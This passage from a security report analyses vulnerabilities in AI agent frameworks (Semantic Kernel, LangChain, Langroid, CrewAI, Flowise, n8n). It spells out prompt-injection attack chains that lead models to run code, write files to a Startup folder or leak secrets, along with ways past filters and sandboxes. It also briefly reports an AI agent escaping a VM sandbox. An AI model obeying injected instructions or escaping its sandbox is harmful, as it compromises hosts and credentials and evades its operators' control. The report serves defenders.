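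The argument from responsibility also depends on the instructions being enough to protect people who followed them. Operators who kept Langflow off the internet could still be attacked through the browser, and those who turned off automatic login could still have the default superuser password in place. An ordinary operator could not have been expected to know about either risk.

Langflow could have kept setup easy without giving every visitor superuser access. Later versions with automatic login already generated a random superuser password if the operator had not chosen one, but never displayed it. Showing that password when the server first started would have added only one step for a new user. Convenience therefore seems a weak reason for the old default, though compatibility with existing installations was a more serious concern.

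The change in 1.13.0 can lock people out of the account that owns their flows if they upgrade without first setting a password. To recover the account, they have to turn automatic login back on temporarily, while keeping the server away from untrusted users. Langflow would probably have caused less disruption by making the change earlier, when fewer people depended on the old behaviour.

Langflow has gone further with webhooks, which are endpoints that other programs call to start a flow. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-8505 describes an earlier default under which anyone who knew a flow's identifier could run the flow as its owner. The developers first changed the default to require an API key. Since version 1.13.2, operators have been unable to turn that requirement off, though they can still turn on automatic login.

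## Model output passed to an interpreter

Logins and firewalls do not control what the model reads, so an attacker can still influence it through prompt injection. The damage depends on what the framework does with the model's output.

Frameworks often pass a model's reply to an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written as text. Python's interpreter runs code this way, and a database engine runs queries. If the framework treats the model's text as safe, anyone who can influence the model can influence what the interpreter does. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model in these attacks usually gives the attacker a way to reach a kind of flaw that web developers have known about for decades, rather than creating the flaw itself.

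### A hotel search that ran Python

The hotel-search agent that Microsoft's researchers attacked kept its data in Semantic Kernel's In-Memory Vector Store. A vector store saves each record with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a program can find the records most similar to a question. Semantic Kernel first narrowed the records with an exact filter, such as a city name. The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, was in this filter.

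1. The user asks for hotels in Paris.
2. The model calls the search tool and fills in "Paris" as the city.
3. Semantic Kernel inserts that word into a line of Python, `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`. A lambda is a short function without a name, and this one checks whether a hotel's city is Paris.
4. Semantic Kernel passes the line to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.
5. The store keeps the hotels that pass the check and compares their meanings with the question.

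Only the quotation marks around "Paris" separated the value from the code, and Semantic Kernel did not check whether the value itself contained a quotation mark. Even an ordinary search for hotels in L'Aquila would have failed, because Python would have parsed the apostrophe as the end of the city's name and the rest as code. An attacker could exploit this by getting the model to search for a "city" that contained a quotation mark followed by Python code.

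The flaw affected agents that used the Python edition of Semantic Kernel before version 1.39.4 and had a search tool backed by this store with its default settings. The attacker also needed a way to get text into the model's input.

Microsoft's advisory for the flaw, *GitHub* (2026), describes a more direct attack that requires no action by a model, on applications that let users submit filter strings. The same line of framework code can therefore be an ecosystem vulnerability in one application and an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability in another. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.9, but in March it knew of no attacks and considered them unlikely.

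### Why the check failed

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen that a filter might contain malicious code, so the framework parsed each filter into a syntax tree, a structured breakdown of the code, and inspected the parts before running it. Microsoft found a way past each of these protections.

- **The filter had to be a lambda.** The researchers put their code inside a lambda, so it passed.
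- **The filter could not contain certain dangerous names.** The list left out several names that the researchers needed, including those for loading a module and running an operating-system command.
- **Python ran the filter without its built-in functions, such as the one that opens files.** The researchers did not need them. Every value in Python is linked to its type, and types are linked to one another. The researchers started from an ordinary empty value and followed these links to a part of Python that loads modules.

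The check also ignored names written in square brackets, which would have given an attacker another way to use a forbidden name.

Version 1.39.4 relies mainly on lists of what a filter may contain. It accepts comparisons, logic, arithmetic, fixed values and calls to approved functions. The only standalone name it allows is the lambda's parameter, `x` in the example. Semantic Kernel still blocks a list of attributes that lead from a value to its type, now as an additional layer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links to a code change described only as blocking dangerous attribute names. If that were the whole fix, it would be worrying, because the original check failed through gaps in such a list.

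Upgrading does not show whether someone has already exploited the flaw. Microsoft advises operators to check the whole period in which they ran a vulnerable version for signs such as the agent's process starting a command line or making unexpected network connections. If they find any, they should treat the machine as compromised and replace the credentials the agent could use.

### A file transfer out of the sandbox

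CVE-2026-25592 involved a Semantic Kernel plugin that lets an agent run Python in a cloud sandbox with its own file system. Functions on the host, the machine where the agent runs, copy files into and out of this sandbox. The vulnerability did not involve running the model's text as code on the host.

The developers of the .NET edition had accidentally labeled the download function as a tool, so the model could call it. Semantic Kernel did not check the save path the model supplied. Microsoft describes the following attack.

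1. Injected instructions make the model use its code tool to create a malicious script in the sandbox, where the script cannot affect the host.
2. The instructions make the model call the download function, with the host's Windows Startup folder as the destination.
3. The host fetches the script and saves it there.
4. Windows runs the script the next time a user signs in.

The sandbox itself did not fail. The script never broke out of it, because Semantic Kernel's own function copied the file to the host.

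In both the Python and .NET editions, the upload function accepted any path on the host. Injected instructions could therefore copy private files into the sandbox, including the SSH keys used to log in to other machines.

Microsoft fixed the .NET flaw in version 1.71.0 by removing the label that exposed the download function to the model. A developer's own code can still call the function, but Semantic Kernel now checks that the destination is inside a permitted directory. It has similar checks for uploads, but developers have to turn them on.

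OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) also lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected, probably because of the upload problem, even though its description mentions only .NET. Python users need 1.39.4 anyway because of the filter flaw. For developers who can't upgrade, OSV recommends a function that inspects each upload or download call and allows only approved paths.

### The same mistake since 2023

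LangChain's early calculator feature had a flaw like this. Language models were unreliable at arithmetic, so the calculator used the model to turn a question into a calculation and Python to work out the answer. According to GCVE's *PYSEC-2023-18* (2023), the calculator passed the model's text to `exec`, which runs entire Python programs. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to run any code. LangChain fixed the flaw, CVE-2023-29374, in April 2023.

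A tool designed for arithmetic can also be unsafe. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023) describes another way to run code through LangChain, using numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. Both LangChain and numexpr had to release fixes.

Langroid, another Python framework, made a similar mistake. One of its agents answers questions about documents, and the model can include a calculation in its plan for finding the answer. Langroid passed this calculation to an evaluation function in pandas, a Python library for working with tables. According to MITRE's *Langroid has a Code Injection vulnerability in LanceDocChatAgent through vector_store* (2025), this let an attacker run commands on the host (CVE-2025-46725). Langroid's developers responded by sanitizing the input to block "the most common attack vectors" and adding warnings to the documentation.

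Langroid had a related flaw in its table agent and also added a filter. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) explains how that filter failed. One check returned "false" on invalid input instead of raising an error to stop the process. The filter also did not block Python's special attributes, so an attacker could use them to get from permitted table operations to the function that runs code. Microsoft's researchers had got past Semantic Kernel's filter in much the same way.

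Database queries have the same problem. A LangChain component for graph databases, which store records and the links between them, let attackers use prompt injection to read or delete data, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024). SQLBot, an application that turns questions into SQL database queries, ran the query from the model's reply without validating it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-33324*.

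CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25879*, an entry from Croatia's computer emergency team, covers a Langroid agent that ran SQL written by a model. If the agent's database account had permission to start programs or access files, an attacker could run code on the database's machine.

Langflow's assistant has had three flaws of this type in 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33873*, the assistant ran the model's Python code while checking it, and version 1.9.0 fixed this. IBM later reported almost the same behaviour in versions up to 1.10.3, where the server ran the code before the user had approved it, so the approval step gave no protection. The third flaw, CVE-2026-110193 from IBM's October bulletin, let users with few privileges run operating-system commands. The Hacker News lists its severity score as 8.8.

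| Flaw | What the model supplies | What acts on it | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-29374 | A calculation | Python | LangChain 0.0.132 | GCVE |
| CVE-2025-46725 | A table calculation | pandas | Langroid 0.53.15 | MITRE |
| CVE-2026-25481 | A table calculation | pandas | Langroid 0.59.32 | INCIBE |
| CVE-2026-25592 | A file path | The host's file system | Semantic Kernel for .NET 1.71.0 | Microsoft |
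| CVE-2026-26030 | A search value | Python | Semantic Kernel for Python 1.39.4 | Microsoft |
| CVE-2026-25879 | An SQL query | A database | Langroid 0.63.0 | CERT.hr |
| CVE-2026-33324 | An SQL query | A database | SQLBot 1.7.1 | NVD |
| CVE-2026-110193 | Component code | The Langflow server | Langflow 1.13.0 | The Hacker News |

Code and queries account for 27 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues identified. One reason developers keep making this mistake may be that a model's reply looks like internal data. It comes from a service they chose, in a format they asked for, so they can easily forget that a stranger may have written part of the prompt.

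### Comparing the repairs

The right fix depends on how much the model needs to supply. For a hotel search, it only needs to supply a value, and the standard protection for values in database queries is a parameterised query. The developer writes the query in advance with a placeholder for the value, and the program sends the query and the value to the database separately. The database never treats the value as an instruction, so quotation marks in it cannot change the query.

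Semantic Kernel could have passed the city as data to a comparison function written in advance. L'Aquila would then have worked, and an attacker could not have injected code through the city name. Microsoft instead kept the Python filter and restricted what it could contain. This lets filters do more than match a single value, but their safety depends on the restrictions being correct.

For a calculator, the model has to write an expression rather than just a value. The framework can parse the expression and accept only a fixed set of operations, such as addition and comparison. This is safer than a blocklist because users will report a legitimate calculation that fails when a developer forgets to permit an operation, whereas a dangerous name missing from a blocklist goes unnoticed until an attacker finds it. The framework can also carry out the permitted operations itself, so the text never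 reaches Python's general interpreter.

Parameterised queries do not help when the model writes the whole query, because the model supplies the instructions as well as the values. Langroid now parses the SQL and by default accepts only SELECT statements. It also blocks known dangerous patterns, which is useful because some databases let a SELECT statement call functions that do more than read data.

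A read-only query can still expose data the user should not see. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe earlier research in which a chatbot turned a plain-language request for the contents of the users table into a valid SELECT statement. The chatbot's database account had access to every table. An account without permission to read the users table would have stopped the attack, however the model phrased the query.

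The framework should resolve a file path, including any ".." sequences, to its final location before checking that it lies inside a permitted directory. Checking the unresolved text can miss a path that starts in the permitted directory and then leaves it. Even a correct check controls only where a file goes, so if the server loads code from the permitted directory, an attacker can still put a harmful file there.

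Hiding a function from the model, as Microsoft did with the download function, is the simplest fix when the model doesn't need to call it. The agent can then no longer save files to the host on its own, so the developer has to write code that saves them at the right moment.

### Whether the model is at fault

The companies that train models are arguably responsible for fixing part of this problem, since these attacks work only when a model follows instructions it should have ignored. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application in which an attacker tries to make an agent send unauthorised network requests from the server. They tried five scenarios on seven models and found large differences in how susceptible the models were. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also considers defence against prompt injection part of the model developers' job, although it describes agent security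 as a responsibility shared with the companies that deploy agents and provide their tools.

Microsoft takes the opposite view, arguing that the model worked as designed when it turned language into tool calls, and that the framework should not have treated the result as trusted. The argument is more credible because Microsoft is faulting its own framework.

The L'Aquila example also supports Microsoft's position. The model would have been right to pass on that name, and the filter would still have treated part of it as code. The model may not have done anything wrong in the case of the users table either. It wrote a query for data that someone asked for, and it could not determine whether that person was allowed to see the table unless the application provided that information.

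A framework also has to work with whichever model a developer picks, including small ones that are easy to manipulate. Even with a resistant model, an attacker can usually rephrase the request and try again, and one success may be enough. By contrast, a parser that rejects function calls does so every time. Better models would help by reducing the number of successful attacks, but the framework's developers are the ones who can remove the flaw.

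### What a framework can guarantee

A framework that treats every model output as if an attacker had written it can guarantee limits on what the output does. A city name is handled only as a city name, a file stays in its directory, and the model can use only the tools that the developer offered. At worst, an attacker can cause the most harmful combination of actions that the developer has permitted, so the choice of tools is a security decision even if every tool works correctly.

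The framework cannot guarantee that a permitted action is the one the user wanted. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack in which someone adds a record to a jobs database containing an instruction to say that there are no job postings. When a user later asks about jobs, the chatbot reads the record and gives that answer. No check on code, queries or paths would catch this, because the reply is an ordinary sentence. An agent with permission to send email could likewise send a confidential document to the wrong person through a correctly formed tool call. Asking the user to confirm important actions helps, provided the user is shown the actual action before the agent takes it.

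A hotel search loses almost no functionality when the model's output is treated as untrusted, because it only needs comparisons. A database agent loses more, because with read-only access it cannot, for example, correct a customer's address. To allow this, a developer has to lift Langroid's restriction and rely on the database's permissions.

Restricting agents to a fixed set of operations most limits those that analyse data by writing Python. LangChain's spreadsheet agent could load Python's maths library when it needed a square root, but a fixed set would have allowed this only if a developer had thought of it beforehand. A longer list would help with common tasks, but people use these agents for questions that nobody anticipated. Since inspecting code is unreliable, a framework that has to run arbitrary code can only limit what that code can reach. CrewAI and Flowise's CSV agent tried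 to do this with sandboxes.

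## Sandboxes that fail to contain code

An agent that answers questions by writing Python needs somewhere to run that code. Developers often separate the code from the host with a "sandbox", but they use that word for very different barriers, some of which provide very little isolation.

### The main kinds of sandbox

A filter inspects code before it runs and rejects anything that contains a forbidden word or function. Some filters search the raw text, while others first parse the code into a syntax tree, as Semantic Kernel's failed filter did. A filter alone does not isolate the code it accepts, which often runs in the server's own process and shares its memory, files and keys.

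A restricted interpreter runs the code in a separate language engine, which has its own memory and can call only the outside functions that the host program gives it. Pyodide, for example, is a version of Python that runs on WebAssembly, a format for programs that can read and write only the memory assigned to them. The engine usually runs inside the host program's process. It protects the host only if it has no exploitable bugs and the host gives it nothing dangerous.

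A container, such as a Docker container, gives code its own files, processes and network settings, but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, disks and network connections.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. It shares the physical machine and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.

An operator can weaken any of these by adding connections to the host, such as a shared folder.

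### CrewAI's fallback

CrewAI is a library for building groups of agents that work together. Its Code Interpreter Tool was supposed to run Python in a Docker container. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes four flaws that Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found in CrewAI. Two of them concern what happened when Docker was unavailable.

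In that case, the tool ran the code in SandboxPython, a weaker environment that relied on a list of forbidden modules. The list left out `ctypes`, a standard module that lets Python call functions written in C. The operating system's own functions are available this way, so code could use them without loading any module on the list. This is CVE-2026-2275. CVE-2026-2287 is CrewAI's failure to make sure that Docker was still running while the agent was in use. An attack goes like this:

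1. A developer lets an agent execute code, either through a setting or by adding the tool.
2. Docker stops running, or the developer never installed it.
3. An attacker uses prompt injection to make the model write Python that loads `ctypes`.
4. CrewAI cannot reach Docker, so it runs the code in SandboxPython.
5. The code calls a C function and takes control of the agent's process on the host.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026) gives the weak fallback a score of 9.6, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2287* (2026) gives the missing check 9.8.

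CrewAI replied that the tool did check for Docker at the start of each execution and that its documentation described the fallback. It acknowledged that the tool switched to the fallback silently and that users might expect Docker's isolation throughout. If CrewAI is right about the check, the problem was what the tool did when the check failed.

A system fails open if it keeps running without its protection when the protection breaks, and fails closed if it stops. The right choice depends on the system, since a fire exit should unlock in a power cut but a hospital's drug cabinet should stay locked. CrewAI's tool and Langroid's table filter both failed open. In Langroid's filter, one check returned "false" instead of stopping the process.

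If a code tool fails closed when Docker is down, the agent returns errors until someone restarts Docker, and users' complaints will alert the operator. With CrewAI's fallback, the agent kept answering questions as usual, so an operator could run it without a container for months without noticing.

### Two CrewAI flaws outside the code tool

CVE-2026-2286 is a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker choose where a server sends network requests. CrewAI's tools for fetching and searching documents did not properly check the web addresses they received. An attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent fetch pages from a company's internal services or contact the cloud provider's metadata address, which gives a cloud machine information about itself, often including temporary credentials.

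CVE-2026-2285 is in the tool that loads JSON files. The tool accepted any file path, so an attacker could read other files on the server. Neither flaw depends on running code, so a working container around the Code Interpreter Tool would not have fixed them. The CERT Coordination Center warned that attackers could use both to steal credentials and could combine all four flaws.

The CERT Coordination Center notified CrewAI of the flaws on 5 January 2026 and published them on 30 March, before a complete patch was available. CrewAI was then planning to add `ctypes` to its list of forbidden modules and considering an option to fail closed.

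By 20 May, CrewAI had removed the Code Interpreter Tool, along with the fallback, and told developers to use external sandboxes such as E2B or Daytona. It had also added central checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools. The checks block private networks and cloud metadata addresses, but an operator can switch them off. CrewAI states that current releases fix all four flaws, but the note does not give version numbers, and its main text still contains the March warning that no complete patch exists.

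Removing the tool was better than adding another name to the list, but a developer who needs an agent to run code must now choose a sandbox and set it up correctly, which CrewAI's checks cannot do for them.

### A spreadsheet question in Flowise

Flowise's CSV Agent had two layers of protection, a filter and Pyodide. GCVE's *GHSA-3HJV-C53M-58JJ* (2026) explains how it handles a question:

1. A user asks something about a spreadsheet that the flow's developer has supplied.
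2. Flowise starts Pyodide and uses pandas to find the name and type of each column.
3. Flowise sends the model this information with the question, and asks for Python code that will produce the answer.
4. The model writes the code.
5. Flowise searches the code for a list of forbidden patterns and rejects it if it finds one.
6. Pyodide runs the code.

The prompt also tells the model to use only table operations and not to import modules or open files. This helps with honest questions, but an attacker can override the instruction with prompt injection.

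In Flowise 3.0.13, a filter was supposed to reject any import other than pandas or numpy, but it could miss another module imported on the same line as pandas. An attacker could use this to run operating-system commands on the server (CVE-2026-41264). Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.1.0.

The Zero Day Initiative reported another flaw in the filter, CVE-2026-70477, on 23 April, two days after the advisory for the earlier one appeared (*Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2026). According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026), the model could still produce malicious Python that got past the blocklist. An attacker needed no login, only a way to send messages to a flow containing the CSV Agent. GitLab scores the flaw 9.0, while OSV's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) scores it 9.5 under a newer version of CVSS. Flowise fixed it in version 3.1.3.

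Pyodide should have contained the code even after the filter failed, but GitLab describes Flowise's Pyodide environment as "unsandboxed". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69264*, an entry for a related flaw, explains why. By default, Pyodide lets Python code call JavaScript. This is fairly safe in a web browser, which restricts what JavaScript can do. But Flowise runs on Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers and lets it open files and start programs. Python code in Flowise could do the same by calling JavaScript, without breaking WebAssembly's memory limits.

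In that related flaw, Flowise inserted the spreadsheet's contents into the Python script that it ran in the second step, before the model had written anything. Flowise never checked this script, so the attacker did not have to get past the filter. Someone with permission to edit flows could plant a malicious spreadsheet, and the next question from any visitor would run the code in it. Version 3.1.3 fixed this too.

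GCVE describes another way to exploit the older flaw, CVE-2026-41264, without manipulating a model. A logged-in attacker could replace the flow's model provider with their own server, which would return malicious Python. The flaw was therefore an ecosystem vulnerability when exploited this way by someone with an account, although it was an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability for attackers who were only visitors.

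### Why blocklists miss equivalent code

Code can get past a blocklist by renaming a function, or by assembling a forbidden word from fragments while it runs, so the whole word never appears in the text. It can also start from a harmless object and follow links to a dangerous one, a method Microsoft's researchers used in Semantic Kernel.

Functions that a sandbox permits can also be dangerous. Flowise could not forbid pandas because the CSV Agent needs it to answer questions, but pandas can do much more than simple calculations.

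- It can save a table to a file. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73484*, Flowise's filter did not block this, so attackers could write files to the server.
- It can load a table from a web address. VulnCheck's *Flowise before 3.1.3 Prompt Injection RCE via CSV Agent* reports that attackers could use this to send requests to internal services. The same filter protected Flowise's agent for Airtable, an online database, which had the same flaw.
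- It can load saved Python objects, which may run code as they load. GitLab's *CVE-2026-69256* (2026) describes this gap.

A developer can add each of these functions to the list after someone reports it, but pandas has hundreds of functions, and a new release can add more.

Filters also have a theoretical limit. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem which implies that no program can correctly predict, for every piece of code, whether the code will do a particular thing when it runs. A filter must therefore sometimes reject harmless code or accept harmful code.

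### Repeated repairs in n8n

n8n is a platform for automating work, in which users connect applications and AI models on screen. The fields of a workflow can contain expressions, which are short pieces of JavaScript. One might pick out a customer's email address from the result of an earlier step. Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, explains that n8n passed each expression to a JavaScript function that compiles and runs text. It relied mainly on a syntax-tree filter to keep this safe.

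In December 2025, n8n disclosed a sandbox flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68613*, a logged-in user could write an expression that ran code with the full privileges of n8n's process. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0, and CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on 11 March 2026.

Researchers kept finding ways around the fixes. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026020960* (2026) attributes CVE-2026-25049 to an incomplete fix for the December flaw. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company Security Joes had found an escape while testing whether it could bypass a February fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026) describes another July escape, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) describes one from September. The table shows what n8n had overlooked in each case.

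| Flaw | Disclosed in 2026 | What n8n overlooked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1470 | January | An outdated JavaScript statement that changes what a name refers to | Nehorai |
| CVE-2026-0863 | January | Details that newer versions of Python attach to error messages | Nehorai |
| CVE-2026-27577 | February | An object that gives access to the server's process | The Hacker News |
| CVE-2026-65591 | July | Some properties that code looks up by a computed name | GitLab |
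| No CVE by 27 July | July | A short way of writing a function | The Hacker News |
| CVE-2026-86083 | September | A shared built-in function that an expression could replace | Lutra Security |

CVE-2026-0863 was in n8n's separate filter for Python code. The filter became unsafe partly because Python 3.10 added the error details that the attack used. A new version of a language can therefore open a gap in a filter that was complete when it was written.

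These attacks generally require an account with permission to edit workflows, but the flaws still matter because n8n stores credentials for the applications it connects. Security Joes warned that the July escape could expose the key that encrypts those credentials, so one editor might obtain credentials belonging to the whole company. The account requirement is also not always a reliable barrier. In February, the n8n releases that fixed CVE-2026-27577 also fixed a flaw that let people without accounts get expressions evaluated through a form.

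n8n eventually stopped relying on the filter. n8n's *Expression engine* states that since versions 2.35.0 and 1.123.73, the server has by default run expressions in a V8 isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own memory. The September flaw did not affect this engine. That is encouraging, though the isolate has been the default for only a few months and researchers have had less time to attack it. The workflow editor, which previews expressions in the user's browser, still uses the old engine by default.

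### What an attacker still has to defeat

CVE-2026-0863 lets an attacker get past n8n's Python filter, and the damage this can do depends on where n8n runs the code. In "internal" mode, the code runs on the same machine as n8n's main process, and Nehorai found that getting past the filter was enough to compromise the whole installation. In "external" mode, which n8n recommends, the code runs in a separate container, so an attacker who gets past the filter needs another exploit to reach the host.

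The methods rank as follows, from weakest to strongest.

1. **Filter alone.** An attacker has to find one expression that the developers did not anticipate. The code then has the same access as the server.
2. **Restricted interpreter.** If the host program leaves a bridge open, as Flowise did, the interpreter adds almost nothing. Otherwise the attacker needs a bug in the engine. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reported two such bugs in Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, described flaws in Pyodide sandboxes that affected seven products.
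3. **Container.** The attacker needs a flaw in the host's kernel or a mistake in the container's setup, such as an exposed Docker socket, through which programs give Docker commands.
4. **Virtual machine.** The attacker has to defeat the hypervisor, or find a weakness in a connection between the virtual machine and the host. This is harder, but SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that an AI agent has managed to escape from one.

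Containers rank above restricted interpreters here because an attacker who escapes from an interpreter usually lands in the framework's own process, which holds the keys. The order is debatable, since code in a container can call hundreds of kernel operations that might contain a flaw, while a carefully configured interpreter may offer only a few operations to attack.

The ranking also applies only while the sandbox is in use. CrewAI's container was stronger than Flowise's interpreter, but when Docker stopped, CrewAI had little more than a blocklist.

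An attacker who wants the data inside a sandbox may not need to escape it. An agent that works on a spreadsheet needs access to the file, and malicious code in the sandbox can send that file to an attacker if network connections are allowed. Operators can limit connections to approved destinations, but this restriction can also fail. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a commercial service, that let agents send data to unapproved destinations.

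## Data mistaken for trusted objects

A sandbox can only restrict code that the framework sends to it. Frameworks also save and reload data, such as chat histories and cached replies, and developers may not think of reloading it as dangerous. In LangChain, reloading data could reveal secret keys or contact an attacker's server. In LangGraph, a related framework for agents that keep a record of their progress, it could run an attacker's commands.

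### Turning objects into text and back

A running program keeps its data in memory as objects. Serialisation turns an object into text or bytes that the program can store or send, and deserialisation rebuilds the object from them.

Suppose a calendar program saves a reminder about a dentist's appointment. The title is ordinary text, but the date is an object that the program can compare with today's date. JSON has no way of writing a date, so the program marks dates with a reserved key, `_object`:

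`{"title": "Dentist", "due": {"_object": "date", "value": "2026-03-14"}}`

When the program loads this line, it finds the key and builds a date.

Now suppose reminders also have a notes field, which can hold any data that another application supplies. If that data contains an `_object` key, the program will build an object from it on loading, because nothing in the file shows who wrote the key.

The usual solution is to escape user data that resembles a marker, altering it so that the loader can tell it from a real one. The calendar program could save any such note inside a wrapper labelled `_plain`. When loading the note, it would remove the wrapper and leave the contents unchanged.

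An unexpected date does little harm, but some formats have markers for more powerful things.

### The missing step in LangChain

LangChain marks its own objects with the key `lc`. Its `dumps()` and `dumpd()` functions serialise data, and `load()` and `loads()` rebuild it. According to Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, a copy of LangChain's advisory for CVE-2025-68664, `dumps()` and `dumpd()` did not escape the `lc` key when it appeared in free-form data.

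Yarden Porat, who also found the CrewAI flaws, reported this one in December 2025. According to Cyata (2025), the flaw was hard to spot because it was a missing step in the saving code, while researchers had concentrated on the loading code. The step had been missing for two and a half years.

An `lc` marker can describe an object for LangChain to create, or it can stand for a secret. Secrets need a marker because a saved connection to a model provider should not contain the provider's key. LangChain saves the key's name instead, and `load()` can look up its value in the program's environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. An attack could go like this:

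1. The attacker uses prompt injection to influence a model's reply.
2. The reply includes extra fields, such as `response_metadata`, that can hold free-form data. One of them now contains an `lc` key and a description of a secret or an object.
3. LangChain serialises the reply, for instance while streaming an agent's progress to the user, and does not escape the key.
4. LangChain later loads the saved reply and treats the attacker's data as one of its own objects.
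5. It looks up the secret or creates the object.

According to the advisory, these response fields are the most common route of attack. But its demonstration starts at the third step, with the malicious data already inside the program, and Cyata withheld its full exploit. It is therefore unclear how reliably an attacker can fill those fields through a prompt.

An application could be vulnerable even if its developer never called `load()`. The advisory lists 12 affected uses, including message history, some caches and the first version of LangChain's event-streaming function, which saved and reloaded data internally. The second version of that function was safe. An application that saved and reloaded a user's own structured data was also vulnerable, even without any action by a model.

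### What an attacker could do

The advisory shows how an attacker could steal a secret from an environment variable. The attack worked only if `load()` was allowed to read environment variables, which was the default before the patch. The attacker also had to name the right variable, but the usual names for provider keys are easy to guess. Finally, the attacker needed a way to see the value. In Cyata's example, the application feeds the chat history back to the model, which might then repeat the secret in an answer.

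Cyata also found a method for attackers who can't see any replies. LangChain creates only objects whose class, or type, is on a permitted list, and most of them do nothing when created. But objects of one class, which connects to Amazon's Bedrock model service, sent a network request immediately. An attacker could choose the address and have LangChain put an environment variable in the request. This works only if the Amazon package is permitted. Cyata reports that it was on the default list, but it isn't among the three permitted packages named in the advisory.

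Cyata had hoped to achieve remote code execution but found no way to do it with `loads()` alone. It came closest with a prompt template in Jinja2, a template language that can run Python when a program fills in the template. Loading the attacker's data creates the template without filling it in, so the code would run only if the application later used the template. Cyata suspected a more direct route existed but had not confirmed one.

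Some secondary reports left out this condition. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664*, for example, states that the flaw lets remote attackers run arbitrary code. Red Hat's severity rating does not fit that claim. It lists a low impact on data integrity and none on availability, although an attacker who could run any code could normally change the program's data or shut it down. SiliconANGLE's *Critical ‘LangGrinch’ vulnerability in langchain-core puts AI agent secrets at risk* (2025) kept the condition, reporting that the flaw could escalate to code execution "under certain conditions".

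CISA's early assessment was more cautious, rating the technical impact as "partial" the day after publication, according to the official CVE record, MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025). CERT/CC's *Technical Impact* defines "partial" as limited control over the software or limited exposure of information.

### Why the severity scores differ

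Red Hat rates the flaw 9.3, which is critical, and lists the same score from the official CVE record but a score of 8.2, below the critical range, from the NVD. An organisation that patches critical flaws first could therefore give this one a different priority depending on which database it uses.

The scores are based on the same ratings except for Scope, which is rated "changed" in the higher score. CERT/CC's *Scope* explains that Scope is "unchanged" if the flaw can affect only resources managed by the same authority as the vulnerable software, and "changed" if the damage can go further.

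NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* does not explain why NVD chose "unchanged" in January 2026. In an unrelated case, NVD analysts chose it because they could not identify a security boundary that the attack crossed. The same reasoning could apply here. LangChain runs inside the developer's program, which can already read its own environment variables, so reading one crosses no boundary. This reasoning does not cover what an attacker later does with a stolen key.

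FIRST, which maintains CVSS, gives a similar example in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*, where a web server reveals its administrator's password to a stranger. The guide tells analysts to score only the disclosure, because they do not know whether the stranger has anywhere to use the password. This supports the NVD's score for the theft of a key. The case for 9.3 is stronger if the score also covers Cyata's second method, in which the attacker makes the program send requests to other machines.

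### The JavaScript version

LangChain's JavaScript edition had almost the same flaw, CVE-2025-68665. According to GCVE's *GHSA-R399-636X-V7F6* (2025), the escaping was missing from the `toJSON()` method. JavaScript calls this method automatically when it converts an object to text, so the call may not appear in a developer's own code.

The advisory demonstrates the theft of an environment secret here too. The setting that allowed this had no explicit default but behaved as if it were on. An attacker could also create objects, but only from classes in the application's import maps, which list the classes that `load()` may use. LangChain supplies a basic map of messages, prompts and documents, and developers can extend it, so the harm from creating objects depends largely on what they have added.

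Averlon's *CVE-2025-68665* is headed "Arbitrary Code Execution", but the official description it reproduces does not mention code execution. It also labels the flaw critical, although it lists a score of 8.6.

### Escaping and stricter defaults

LangChain fixed both editions by adding the missing escape. The saving functions now wrap free-form data that contains an `lc` key, and the loading functions unwrap it and return it as plain data. Both editions also stopped reading secrets from environment variables by default.

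By default, `load()` in the Python edition now also rejects Jinja2 templates and creates only classes from LangChain's core package, which excludes the Amazon class. The JavaScript edition already had import maps, so its developers did not add another list, but they limited how deeply saved data can be nested because extremely deep nesting could crash a program.

Escaping protects data only if it passes through LangChain's saving functions. An attacker who can send text directly to `load()` can leave out the wrapper. In *LangChain load() is basically eval()* (2026), the security training company SecDim argued that the patch left the underlying problem in place, because `load()` still interprets its input as instructions for creating objects and finding secrets. SecDim proposed splitting `load()` into separate functions for parsing the text, checking it against a policy, and creating the approved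 objects. Developers could then check untrusted data without creating objects from it.

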